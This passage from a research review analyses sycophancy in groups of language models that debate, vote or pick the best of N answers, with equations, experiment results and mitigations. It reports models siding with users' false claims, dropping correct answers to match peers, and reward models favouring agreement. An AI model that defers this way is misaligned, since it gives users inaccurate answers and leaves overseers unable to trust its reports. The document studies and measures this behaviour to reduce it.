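The other copies' combined pull is about $\lambda z\,m(t)$. Adding the copy's own lean and dividing by the randomness gives $x = [\lambda z\,m(t) + h]/T$. The copy then chooses +1 with probability $e^{x}/(e^{x}+e^{-x})$, and −1 otherwise. Its expected answer is the difference between the two probabilities, $(e^{x}-e^{-x})/(e^{x}+e^{-x})$, which is the function $\tanh x$. Averaging over identical copies gives

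$$m(t+1) = \tanh\!\left[\frac{\lambda z\,m(t) + h}{T}\right]$$

plus random noise that shrinks as the copies read more answers.

The ratio $\lambda z/T$, which I'll call the coupling, determines whether a small majority grows. When $x$ is small, $\tanh x$ is nearly equal to $x$, so with no lean, each round multiplies a small imbalance by about the coupling. The imbalance dies away if the coupling is below 1 and grows until nearly the whole group agrees if it is above 1. The change at 1 is abrupt in an infinitely large group but gradual in a group of ten.

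If 60% of copies agree with the user in one round, the three models predict different shares for the next. In *Debate or Vote*, the expected share stays at 60%. In Okawa's model, with no lean, it falls to 55% at a coupling of 0.5 and rises to 65% at 1.5. In Estornell and Liu's model, it rises to nearly 100% when there are very many similar answers.

Okawa tested the model on choices with no correct answer, such as picking one of two symbols or giving a task to either Jane or John. The software could raise the probability of one option by a set amount in every copy. Of these experiments, this one is the most similar to a user stating a view, because it pushes every copy in the same direction. At low temperatures, even a weak push led to near-unanimity, but high temperatures prevented it. The same pattern appeared when ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, recommended investments.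 At a temperature of 0.1, they settled within a round or two on portfolios concentrated in the United States.

Changing the temperature doesn't isolate conformity, however, because $T$ in the equation divides both the copy's own lean and the pull of its peers. A copy with $h = 0.1$ chooses the favoured option 55% of the time at $T = 1$, but 73% at $T = 0.2$, without reading anyone's answer. In the investment experiment, the concentration grew after the first round, so reading other answers or revising probably contributed. The experiment lacked a no-peer control, which would have separated these two effects.

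Consensus also weakened when each copy read fewer of the others and when groups mixed different models. Groups of three that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek, an open Chinese model, ended with $m$ between −0.5 and 0.2 over a range of pushes, compared with −0.7 to 0.5 for groups of one model. Okawa closely predicted the mixed groups' results from values of $\lambda$ and $h$ fitted only to the unmixed groups, which is good evidence for the equation. Even true copies became less biased when they ran at slightly different temperatures. The paper is inconsistent about the effects of showing the copies' confidence and telling them to please the other participants. It describes both changes as raising conformity but also as weakening consensus.

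The fitted values of $\lambda$ were positive for Llama, the base version of Qwen and DeepSeek, with DeepSeek's the largest, but negative for the GPT variants. A copy with negative conformity tends to move away from the majority, yet groups of GPT-4.1 Nano still became nearly unanimous at low temperatures. If the negative value is right for that model, its unanimity must have come from its own lean and the low temperature, despite the other copies pulling slightly the other way.

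### Adding a user to Okawa's equation

Okawa did not model a user, but a user's stated view can be added to the equation as a lean that all the copies share. Suppose the copies would otherwise be evenly split, and the user's remark gives each of them $h/T = 0.1$. Then 55% agree with the user in the first round. Agreement settles near 60% with a coupling of 0.5 and near 95% with a coupling of 1.5. If conformity is negative, with a coupling of −0.5, agreement settles at 53%, so the debate slightly reduces the user's influence.

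These figures assume a very large group and many rounds. With only five copies, chance matters much more. The last column below gives exact values for five copies, each counting all five answers, including its own.

| Round | Coupling 0.5, large group | Coupling 1.5, large group | Coupling 1.5, five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 57% | 62% | 59% |
| 3 | 59% | 72% | 62% |
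| 5 | 59% | 89% | 65% |

In the group of five, the first answers often favour the side against the user by chance, and conformity then strengthens that side. After five rounds, the majority is against the user in a third of the debates. In the no-user control, average agreement is 50% by symmetry. The user effect is therefore 5 points for a single copy and 15 for the group, an amplification of 10 points, which is far less than the 40 points that the large-group equation eventually gives.

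The user's influence also depends on when the user speaks. Suppose a large group with a coupling of 1.5 has already settled against the user's view, with only 7% in favour, when the user first speaks. A push of 0.1 then raises agreement only to about 10%. But a push of just over 0.2 moves the whole group to the user's side, even though it would move an undecided single copy only from 50% to 60%. Near such a threshold, two experiments with slightly different wording could lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

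### Choosing the best of N answers

Best-of-N selection returns whichever of $N$ answers a reward model scores highest, so its effect on agreement with the user depends on how the scores relate to that agreement.

Suppose each answer independently agrees with the user with probability 0.3, and the software chooses the highest-scoring of five. If the scores are unrelated to agreement, the chosen answer agrees 30% of the time. If every agreeing answer outscores every disagreeing one, the chosen answer agrees unless all five disagree, which gives a rate of $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%. If every disagreeing answer scores higher instead, the chosen answer agrees only when all five do, which happens 0.2% of the time.

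Shapira and colleagues proved a general formula. Let $a$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, and let $U$ be the proportion of the model's possible answers that score no higher. An answer wins if the other $N-1$ all score lower, which has probability $U^{N-1}$. Any of the $N$ answers could be the winner, so the change in the agreement rate is

$$\Pr(\text{chosen answer agrees}) - \Pr(\text{single answer agrees}) = N\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,\,U^{N-1})$$

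The covariance is positive when agreeing answers are over-represented among the top scores. As $N$ grows, $U^{N-1}$ becomes tiny for all but the highest-scoring answers, so the average score can mislead. Suppose again that 30% of answers agree with the user. A tenth of those score above every other answer, and the rest score below every disagreeing answer. Agreement falls from 30% for a single answer to 14% for the best of five, but rises to 78% for the best of fifty. A developer who tested only small values of $N$ would think that selection reduced sycophancy.

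Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict the effect of selection. Using answers from a different model, they divided prompts containing a user's false belief by whether agreeing or correcting answers scored higher on average. As $N$ grew, best-of-$N$ selection made agreement more common on prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less common on the rest. Agreeing answers had the higher average on only about 30 to 40% of prompts, so selection should favor correcting the user on most questions of this kind. The overall effect depends on the mix of questions and the size of each shift.

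Whatever the scoring rule, selection can return an answer that agrees with a false claim only if at least one copy gives such an answer. Selection is most dangerous when the copies are divided and the reward model has learned to score agreement highly.

In selection, unlike in a vote, the user's opinion can influence the result twice, first through the answers the copies write and then through the scores the reward model gives them. One remedy is to remove the opinion from the reward model's prompt. Another is to subtract points for agreement, which Papadatos and Freedman tried in 2024. According to Shapira and colleagues, this reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. But it requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a penalty on all agreement would also lower the scores of answers that agree with a user who is right.

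### What the equations leave out

The models of voting and debate mostly reduce an answer to a label. In *Debate or Vote*, an answer that points out the missing $5 for food counts the same as a careless answer of 8. Estornell and Liu's model leaves some room for reasons, since a good explanation can be much more probable under one latent concept than another, but its theorems don't establish how often a sound argument will beat a popular one. These models are therefore more trustworthy for matters of taste and opinion than for problems where one copy can show another its mistake.

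The models also leave out any effect the user might have on how much weight the copies give each other. In the extension of Okawa's equation, the user's remark changes only $h$. But a copy that has read the remark might give more weight to peers that agree with the user than to those that don't, so $\lambda$ would depend on which side a peer had taken. Two copies that agreed with the user could then outweigh three that disagreed. To detect this, an experimenter would have to show a copy the same mixture of peer answers several times, changing only which of them the user had endorsed.

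## Experiments in which a user states a view to a group of models

The starting value in the equations for votes and debates is how often a single copy sides with the user. In recent measurements, this ranges from almost never to most of the time, depending on the model, the question and how the user states the opinion.

### How far a single model moves

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven commercial models on 240 short stories in which a narrator describes something they did. Each model first judged the action wrong or acceptable. A user then replied, and the model answered again. The control omitted the user's reply but kept the rest of the conversation unchanged, to measure how often a model changes its verdict just because it answers twice. The table shows how many percentage points more often models changed their verdicts than in the control.

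| Model | User states the opposite opinion, fairly confidently | User mildly questions the verdict, without offering another |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Claude Opus 5 did not shift in either case. Across ten of the models, rankings based on responses to opinions were almost unrelated to rankings based on responses to challenges, so calling one model more sycophantic than another means little without specifying what the user said. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in its system card for Sonnet 5 that sycophancy had improved markedly since Sonnet 4.6. In the table, Sonnet 5 also appears less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 when the user questions an answer, but more sycophantic when the user states an opinion, which is the case that matters most here.

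The effect of the user's opinion also varied widely between stories. Huang and Zhang collected 21 verdicts from each model on every story. The effect was about 40 points larger where those verdicts were clearly split than where all 21 agreed, and it was 92 points on the ten stories that split Sonnet 5. Undecided questions like these are also the ones where a vote can amplify a small push from the user, but a group can add at most 8 points to an effect of 92.

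Other tests show higher starting rates of agreement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an assistant with no special instructions matched the user's stated view on 72 to 80% of two-option questions about philosophy, language research and politics. An assistant that ignored the user would have matched about half. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment that used questions with a right answer. When the user named a wrong answer, models from seven families agreed 64% of the time on average, with rates from 47 to 95% depending on the family.

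Some newer figures are lower, but they measure other things. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test with false premises. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card, Mythos Preview passed 80% of the time and the smaller Haiku 4.5 passed 57% of the time. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's results from running an automatic classifier over real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. It looked for undeserved praise as well as agreement, and real conversations have no control in which the user doesn't state the opinion.

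### A user and six different models

Kasprova and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of how a user's opinion affects a group discussion among models. The group had six models, all small by 2026 standards: two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and four Qwen models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion.

The questions came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Kasprova and colleagues took 50 each from professional law, business ethics, elementary mathematics, machine learning and high-school biology. For each question, the software picked a wrong option at random. The prompt presented this option as the user's answer and asked whether it was factually correct, and each model replied only "correct" or "incorrect". The models answered alone in the first of five rounds. In each later round, each model read the others' answers from the previous round, but not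 its own, and answered again.

Kasprova and colleagues used three measures of sycophancy. Let $u_i$ be the wrong option that the user endorses on question $q_i$. Let $m(q_i)$ be the option a model picks when no user is mentioned, and $m(q_i,u_i)$ its verdict on the user's claim. There are $N$ questions, and $K$ is the set of those on which the model's own choice differs from the user's. The *agreement rate* covers all the questions:

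$$\mathrm{AR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[m(q_i,u_i)=\text{correct}\big]$$

*Stance-change sycophancy* covers only the questions in $K$:

$$\mathrm{SCS} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i\in K} \mathbf{1}\big[m(q_i,u_i)=\text{correct}\big]$$

*Confident sycophancy* replaces each yes or no with the probability that the model gives to the word "correct":

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i\in K} P\big(m(q_i,u_i)=\text{correct}\big)$$

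Suppose a model, asked neutrally, picks the user's option on 10 of 100 questions. When the user states that option, the model endorses it on 9 of those 10 questions and on 18 of the other 90. Its agreement rate is 27% (27 of 100), and its stance-change sycophancy is 20% (18 of 90). Confident sycophancy would also reflect the questions on which the model nearly agreed.

Stance-change sycophancy comes close to measuring a user's effect on a single model, but its two prompts differ in more than the presence of a user. The neutral prompt offers four options, while the other asks for a verdict on one claim, and some models may tend to call any single claim correct. Asking "Is the answer B?" with no user would have separated that tendency from deference. The form of a question can matter a good deal. When Huang and Zhang asked for yes-or-no answers, pressure from the user shifted models toward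 the word "no", separately from any change in their verdicts.

In the plain discussion, accuracy fell over the five rounds, meaning that agreement with the user rose. The user was always wrong, so accuracy was the share of answers that rejected the user's claim, and a model that replied "incorrect" to everything would have scored 100%. Smaller models changed their answers more often than larger ones.

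The models that deferred most to the user after discussion were different from those that deferred most when tested alone. In single-model tests on all 57 MMLU subjects, Qwen 14B was consistently the most likely to endorse the user's claim. It did so on half of the machine-learning questions and 43% of those in elementary mathematics, while Qwen 32B almost never did. After the plain discussion, sycophancy tended to be highest in law and business ethics, particularly among the two Llama models. The single-model tests covered many more subjects, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison, but it suggests that how a model behaves when tested alone is a poor guide to how it behaves in a group.

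Kasprova and colleagues also tried to trace which models influenced which. Whenever a model changed its answer, they credited every peer that had given the new answer in the round before. The two Llama models received more credit than the others. But if Qwen 7B switches to "correct" after a round in which only the two Llamas said "correct", both get credit, even if Qwen 7B switched because it had read the user's claim again. With only two possible answers, a model that often sides with the user will receive credit for most switches toward the user, whether or not it influenced them. Measuring influence would require changing one peer's answer while keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

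### Telling the models which peers defer

Kasprova and colleagues then told the models how sycophantic their peers were. They scored each model on a separate set of 250 questions, converted the scores into labels from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic", and added the labels to the prompt along with the peers' answers. They tried scores based on a model's answers alone, on its final answers in practice discussions, and on how often it switched to the user's side during those discussions.

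All three kinds of score helped. The simplest, based on answers the models gave alone, helped most. It raised the accuracy of the final majority by 10.5 percentage points, meaning that the majority endorsed the user's false claim that much less often. Llama 3B improved most, by 22 points. Kasprova and colleagues also report on their conference poster that sycophancy after discussion fell by 8.8% for the whole group.

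The gain is unlikely to be due to chance. With 250 questions, the standard error of a difference between two independent rates is at most 4.5 points, and Kasprova and colleagues found a gain of 14 points when they repeated the experiment on 15 other subjects.

But some of the effect may have come from the wording of the prompt. To explain the labels, the prompt said that a more sycophantic model had been more likely "to validate the user's incorrect stance", which strongly hints that this user is wrong. Random rankings, which came with the same explanation but no real information about the peers, also generally lowered sycophancy, though by less than the real ones. Their effect on accuracy was mixed, and some models became less accurate in some subjects. So the real rankings probably contributed something beyond the hint.

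Neither part of the benefit carries over easily to copies of one model. The copies all have the same expected score, so they can't be ranked unless their prompts or roles differ. The hint would still work on them, but only while the user is wrong. If the user were right half the time, the same hint could push the copies to reject good answers. I'd want to see that tested before anyone put such labels into a product.

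### Did discussion amplify the sycophancy?

Kasprova and colleagues conclude in their poster that discussion among several models amplifies sycophancy. Agreement with the user rose during the plain discussions, but the experiment can't establish that the exchange caused the rise. They report no discussion of the same claims without a user, and no test in which a model answered five times without seeing its peers' answers.

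The shift toward the user is puzzling because the models, when answering alone, rejected the user's claim on most questions. A group that followed its majority would usually have moved away from the user. The models may have given extra weight to peers that agreed with the user. Alternatively, the peers may have had little effect, and the models may have shifted because every round's prompt repeated the user's claim.

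Random changes of answer could also raise agreement with the user. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) found that six older models changed 4 to 11% of their answers when someone merely asked whether they were sure. If a model alone accepts the user's claim on 10% of questions, and the longer prompt in later rounds makes it reverse its answer at random 8% of the time, agreement rises to about 16%, because the model had many more rejections than acceptances to reverse. A no-peer control with prompts of the same length would detect this effect.

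The models may also have changed their answers more readily because they could not see their earlier ones. Huang and Zhang found that a model keeps its previous answer much more often when shown it than when answering afresh. In most debates, including the common protocol of Du and colleagues, each copy sees its own last answer, so the rise in agreement with the user might be smaller there.

Another limitation is that the models gave one-word answers, so none could explain why the user was wrong. The discussion was closer to repeated voting than to a debate. If one model had worked out an answer correctly, the others learned only that it disagreed. Exchanging reasons might have helped the group resist the user, but it would also have let models invent reasons for the user's answer. Huang and Zhang's arithmetic tests suggest that both can happen, because including a worked derivation in a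 model's earlier answer could help the model stick to a wrong answer as well as a right one.

The results with rankings show that discussion does not always increase agreement with the user. With the same six models and the same mistaken user, accuracy rose over the rounds once the prompt included the labels. Adding a few sentences to the prompt was enough to reverse the change, whatever its cause.

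### Evidence on copies of one model

None of the published experiments seems to have had identical copies debate a question both with and without a user's stated view, or to have tested a group of models with a user who was sometimes right.

In several studies of groups of models, no user states a view. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares debate among identical copies of a model with self-correction by isolated copies. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) uses "sycophancy" to mean excessive agreement among the models themselves. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) also studies deference within groups of models, and leaves to future work whether the same internal mechanism produces conformity to a user's preferences.

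*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) provides the most useful comparison for matters of opinion. Groups of two or three models discussed 50 questions about political and social issues, with no user's view in the prompt. Some groups were copies of one model, and others mixed different models. Members exchanged full arguments and stated their current choice among the listed options in every reply. In debates between two copies of one model, members changed their choice in only 4.1% of turn-to-turn comparisons. From the start of a debate to a member's last turn, the choice stayed the same in 92 to 97% of comparisons, depending on the type of group.

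If copies changed their choices as rarely after reading a user's opinion as they do without one, debate could not amplify the opinion's effect much. At most 8% of choices would change during the debate with a user, and at most 8% during the debate without one. The average user effect would grow by at most 16 percentage points, even if every change with a user went toward the user's opinion and every change without a user went away from it. In practice, the changes would partly cancel, though a majority vote could still increase the effect. Nobody seems to have checked whether a user's opinion makes copies change their choices more often.

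In Qian's debates, 71 to 96% of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker when the prompt told members to look for common ground, compared with 10 to 19% when it told them to stress-test each other's positions. Yet the final choices hardly changed. A user who read a friendly debate among copies could easily mistake this agreement for a growing consensus, when the copies had mostly held the same positions from the start.

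Evidence on ensembles is almost as thin. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) states that, as far as its authors know, researchers have used votes over repeated answers to improve reasoning but not to reduce sycophancy. At least one study, *MONICA* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), is a partial exception. It tested a method that detects and suppresses sycophancy while a model reasons, and included a majority vote over five answers from one model as a baseline. The multiple-choice questions came both with and without a suggested wrong answer. Comparing these two conditions is the right way to measure the user's effect on a vote, although the study was designed to test the new method.

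Hu and colleagues and Kasprova and colleagues always had the user suggest a wrong answer, as did *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) in its tests of single models. Deference is easy to recognise when the user makes a false claim without giving reasons, but none of this work can distinguish a group that weighs the user's claim from one that has learned to reject whatever the user says. If the user were right on half the questions, a group that always answered "incorrect" would score 50% instead of 100%.

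The missing experiment would also need more questions than Kasprova and colleagues used. In the earlier example with an amplification of 7 points, the standard error is about 5 points with 250 questions, if the four rates are independent. Reducing it to 3.5 points, half the amplification, would take about 570 questions, or usually fewer if every group and single copy gets the same ones.

### Hiding the user's view from some copies

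The simplest way to stop a copy from deferring to a user's opinion is to withhold it. Christian and Mazor tried this with GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026). They gave a model that had read the user's opinion the answer of a fresh copy that had read the same question without the opinion. This made the models much less sycophantic. Telling them to ignore the opinion, or to answer as if they didn't know it, did not work and occasionally backfired.

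Christian and Mazor's tests on race and gender illustrate how badly a model can fail to answer as if it lacked information it has been given. The models made yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Mentioning the person's race and gender changed the odds of a yes, up or down, typically by a factor of about 4 for Qwen and 47 for GPT-4.1. When the prompt mentioned them but asked what the model would have decided without that information, the odds differed even more from those when it was left out, typically by a factor of about 235 for Qwen and 10,000 for GPT-4.1.

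The models could also call a fresh copy of themselves on their own initiative, but did so unreliably. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen called a copy in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. Qwen sometimes left the person's race or gender in the message it sent, and some calls omitted the question. To hide a user's opinion from the copy, it would be safer for the surrounding software to remove the opinion and call the copy every time.

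This method uses two copies, but only one reads the other's answer, so it is closer to critique than to debate. The copy that sees the user's opinion also gives the final answer, and in a minority of cases it replaced the other copy's answer with one that agreed with the user. These cases are easy to find because the software records both answers.

An ensemble can answer by vote, so no single copy has to decide the final answer. In the earlier example, the user's remark raised each copy's chance of agreeing from 30% to 60%, and the chance that a majority of five copies agreed from 16% to 68%. If only two of the five copies read the remark, the majority agrees 34% of the time. Hiding the user's opinion from some of the copies therefore removes much of its effect. It also lets the developer keep estimating that effect by comparing the answers of copies that read the opinion with the answers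 of those that didn't.

Hiding everything the user said would be a mistake, though. In the party problem, the copies don't need to see the opinion "I think it's eight", but they do need the fact that "Mark also has to pay for food". Software that separates opinions from facts will make errors, and many real messages mix the two in one sentence.

Hiding the user's opinion from some copies may work only for the first round of a debate. In later rounds, those copies read the answers of copies that have seen the opinion. If those answers follow the user, the opinion looks like the independent judgement of other copies, and a copy may be more likely to adopt it than if it had known the opinion came from the user. To keep the opinion out of the whole debate, a developer would have to hide it from every copy at least until the last round is over.

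## Experiments on copies debating factual questions with no stated view

When no user states a view, researchers can measure how strongly copies sway one another. The questions in these studies have known answers, so researchers can count a changed answer as a correction or a new mistake. Some groups were copies of one model, while others mixed models that differ in their errors and abilities.

### Ten copies and two controls

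In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna had ten copies of one model answer each question over three rounds. They tested three small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B. In the second and third rounds, each copy saw its own last answer and the other nine copies' answers, stated confidence and shortened explanations. The prompt included a warning that the others might be wrong. The most common answer after the third round became the group's answer.

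Two control groups also answered three times and voted. In the self-correction control, copies received the same kind of prompt but saw only their own last answer. In the other control, copies read explanations written for unrelated problems, to test whether extra text in the prompt changes answers by itself. Those explanations contained sensible reasoning, so a copy could still have picked up a useful arithmetic step from them.

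The arithmetic questions were school word problems with unusually large numbers. The exam questions came from difficult subjects such as college physics and formal logic. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions and model | One copy, one answer | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen | 26 | 59 | 61 | 63 |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 20 | 39 | 41 | 40 |
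| Arithmetic, Ministral | 25 | 21 | 48 | 31 |
| Exams, Qwen | 57 | 61 | 67 | 65 |
| Exams, Llama | 46 | 45 | 48 | 44 |
| Exams, Ministral | 54 | 62 | 65 | 65 |

Debate beat a single answer in four of the six rows, but self-correction beat debate in all six, so the gains probably came from answering three times and voting.

The sizes of these gaps are less certain. Qwen answered 1,017 arithmetic problems, but every other row is based on 100 questions, repeated in three runs. Ministral's 28-point deficit in arithmetic is far too large to be due to chance. Llama's deficits were not statistically significant, and differences of a few points on 100 exam questions could easily change with another set of questions.

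Debate also processed 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as self-correction, mostly because every copy had to read the others' explanations. On the exam questions, one Qwen copy with a longer answer limit and an instruction to check its work scored 67% using about 600 tokens, while the ten debating copies scored 61% using about 17,400.

### More agreement without more accuracy

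Debate made the Qwen and Llama copies agree with each other more. On exam questions, an average of 90% of the Qwen copies gave the group's most common answer after debate, compared with 82% after self-correction. For Llama, the figures were 80% and 64%. The extra agreement did not make the answers more accurate.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also varied how many peers each Qwen copy could read. With two, four and nine peers, agreement on exam questions rose from 82% to 85% to 90%, as Okawa's equation would suggest, but accuracy stayed at 60 or 61%. A higher sampling temperature made first answers more varied, lowering first-round agreement on arithmetic from 58% to 50%, but agreement after debate was still above 80% and accuracy barely changed.

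The paper attributes debate's poor results to three failures. In "sycophantic conformity", copies adopt the most common answer among their peers. In "contextual fragility", other copies' explanations disrupt a copy's correct reasoning. In "consensus collapse", the vote rejects a correct answer that at least one copy gave. The evidence is stronger for some of these failures than for others.

The paper reports a conformity rate of 85.5% for Qwen on exam questions. In its tables on mixed groups and on a reasoning model, the same measure counts every copy that matches its peers' most common answer, even if it never changed its own. If the 85.5% includes such copies, it is a poor measure of conformity, because 87% of the copies already agreed in the first round, before reading their peers' answers. The difference in agreement between debate and self-correction better measures peer influence. For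 Qwen, it was 8 points on exam questions and 11 on arithmetic. For Llama, it was 16 and 21 points, respectively.

Ministral's trouble with arithmetic looks like fragility rather than conformity. Its copies abandoned 70% of their correct answers after reading the others' work, but conformity would have increased their agreement with one another, and they agreed less than they did after self-correction. On the exam questions, a length limit caused part of debate's apparent failure. In an early version, 82% of Ministral's final-round answers in debate were cut off before stating a choice. Raising the limit reduced debate's deficit from 26 points to 3.

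The measure of consensus collapse is hard to interpret. If ten copies guessed at random among four options, at least one would pick the right answer 94% of the time, so the presence of a correct answer in the group doesn't show that any copy knew it. On exam questions, copies of all three models rejected an available correct answer more often in votes after self-correction than in votes after debate.

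### Giving up correct answers

Wynn and colleagues compared the accuracy of a vote on the first answers with that of a vote after two rounds of debate, using groups of three. They tested copies of three models on three sets of questions, and accuracy fell in six of the nine comparisons and rose in three. With copies of Mistral 7B, accuracy on general exam questions fell from 34% to 24%, while with copies of GPT-4o mini it never changed by more than a percentage point on any set. Accuracy fell further in some groups that mixed different models. With one Llama and two Mistrals, it dropped from 40% to 28% on the same exam questions, although other mixtures improved.

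Across the groups, models that changed an answer went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Models were more likely to abandon a correct answer the fewer peers shared it.

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) shows the size of this majority effect more clearly. Its puzzles have knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. Models discussed one character at a time and then revised their answers. A model that began in a correct majority was still correct after the discussion more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, a Gemini 2.5 Flash model that began in it corrected its answer 34% of the time, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so as little as 4% of the time.

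Majority pressure may not explain all of that difference. Wrong majorities form more often on difficult steps, where a model working alone might also have stayed wrong. Most of the teams also mixed different models, so the rates may not hold for copies of one model.

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* tests whether agreeableness causes such changes. It defines sycophancy between models as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the task. A debater might drop a correct answer to match a peer, for example, or a judge might endorse an answer because it sounds polished. The research team, based mainly at Amazon, used three measures:

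- The *disagreement collapse rate* covers debates that begin divided, with at least one correct answer. It is the share that fail to end with everyone correct.
- The *negative agreement rate* is how often a debater abandons a correct answer while the group is divided.
- The *sycophancy score* is a grade from 0 to 100, given by GPT-5 mini, for how much a debater echoes others without reasoning independently.

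On common-sense questions, the collapse rate was 86% for pairs of Llama 3.3 70B copies and 49% for groups of three. A debate that stays divided also counts as a collapse, so these figures don't measure how often the copies settled on a shared mistake.

Debaters with higher sycophancy scores abandoned correct answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. This is weaker evidence that agreeableness was the cause than it appears, because GPT-5 mini was instructed to look for answers changed to match other debaters when scoring sycophancy, so the two measures partly count the same events.

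### When following the majority is sensible

A copy that follows its peers may simply be using the evidence well. Suppose each copy has a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, independently of the others. One copy says yes and reads that two others said no. The odds that yes is correct are

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \left(\frac{0.3}{0.7}\right)^2 = \frac{3}{7}$$

so no has a 70% chance of being correct, and the first copy should switch. In effect, it has learned that its own answer was an unlucky draw from the model they all share. If the other two answers are not independent and count only once, however, the odds are even.

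Debate among true copies can produce large gains in accuracy. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, tracked the first majority answer in 6,525 debates, each among three copies of the same open model. Debate turned 251 correct majorities wrong and 804 wrong ones correct. Stopping after the first vote would have avoided the 251 losses but lowered overall accuracy by 8.5 percentage points.

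Ties may account for a good part of this gain. If three copies gave three different answers, the software chose the option that came first alphabetically. Debate could replace that arbitrary choice with a majority. In a follow-up by Li and colleagues, copies that debated and copies that revised alone started from the same first answers. Across 12 combinations of models and questions, revising alone was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate when ties counted as wrong. When ties instead earned the average score of a random pick among the tied answers, revising alone ranged from 1.6 points less accurate than debate to 0.4 points more accurate.

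Debate therefore seems to have helped mainly by settling ties. This helps someone who needs one answer, and three copies tie often enough for it to matter. Ties should be rarer with ten copies, which may partly explain why debate did so poorly against self-correction in *The Cost of Consensus*.

That paper also contains an exception. Ten copies of Qwen3-8B, running in a mode that reasons at length before answering, scored 90% on exam questions after debate, compared with 87% for self-correction and 86% for a vote on the first answers. The test had only 100 questions, and debate did slightly worse than self-correction on arithmetic, so this is weak evidence that stronger reasoners may benefit from debate.

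Other gains are larger, but no comparison shows what caused them. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, three copies of Qwen3-32B scored 72% on difficult exam questions, compared with 66% for one copy, but a simple vote might have produced some of that gain. Wu and colleagues used puzzles, and the share solved completely rose from 17% to 69% with four characters and from 3% to 36% with eight. But the discussion also made the models work through each puzzle one character at a time, and GPT-5 settled any ties. A lone model taking the same steps might also have improved a great deal.

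In a review of earlier work, Qian notes that results differ even among comparisons that use equal compute. Debate or another way of combining answers does better than a vote over independent answers at some amounts of compute and worse at others.

Human groups face the same trade-off between learning from others and copying their mistakes. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 human group chats with chats among copies of each of three models. Both kinds of group did versions of the Wason task, choosing which cards to turn over to test a rule. The average human score, the proportion of cards handled correctly, rose from 0.59 before discussion to 0.71 after. Groups of copies improved by 0.02 to 0.12, depending on the model.

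The models followed majorities more often than people did. This helped when the majority's answer was better than the follower's and hurt when it was worse, which is almost true by definition. More surprisingly, when all three models began with the correct answer, 35% of groups still ended with a lower average score. These figures combine groups of copies with mixed groups, but neither kind had a mistaken majority at the start, so at least one model must first have changed its correct answer for another reason, such as a random error on answering again or a bad argument in the chat. Tak and colleagues did not have a control in which models answered again without peers, so they could not separate these possibilities.

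### Attempts to make models less conformist

Wynn and colleagues told models that a correct answer would earn one point and a wrong answer none, and instructed them to maximise their total. The models did not abandon significantly fewer correct answers, and in many cases they abandoned more. This doesn't rule out a habit of agreeing with peers, but it suggests that reminding models to value correctness is not enough to keep them from abandoning correct answers. This may be because a model that treats agreement as evidence will still follow the majority when it is trying to answer correctly.

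*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* instead varied the debaters' personalities, using prompts with eight levels from a stubborn "troublemaker" to an agreeable "peacemaker". When two copies of Qwen3-32B debated common-sense questions, their accuracy was 83.6% with ordinary prompts. It was lowest, at 82.0%, when both were peacemakers. The best of 45 combinations reached 83.9%, but a gain of 0.3 points over ordinary prompts could easily be luck.

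Personalities mattered more when Qwen debated Llama, with accuracy ranging from 79.0% to 82.1%. The team recommends mixing agreeable and stubborn debaters because many of the best combinations across its tests paired the two types. In this test, though, two stubborn debaters did best. Changing how agreeable a judge was had little effect on final accuracy.

Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025), in *CONSENSAGENT*, tried rewriting the question during the debate. They first paired GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o mini, which is from the same family but isn't a true copy. On questions where the two didn't agree immediately, one model copied the other in 21 to 42% of exchanges, depending on the question set.

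Pitre and colleagues' system checks whether most models are repeating their answers without reaching agreement, models are swapping answers, or a model has adopted a peer's answer with a very similar explanation. If it detects any of these problems, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task rewrites the prompt. They report that the system beat both single models and ordinary debate on all six sets of questions.

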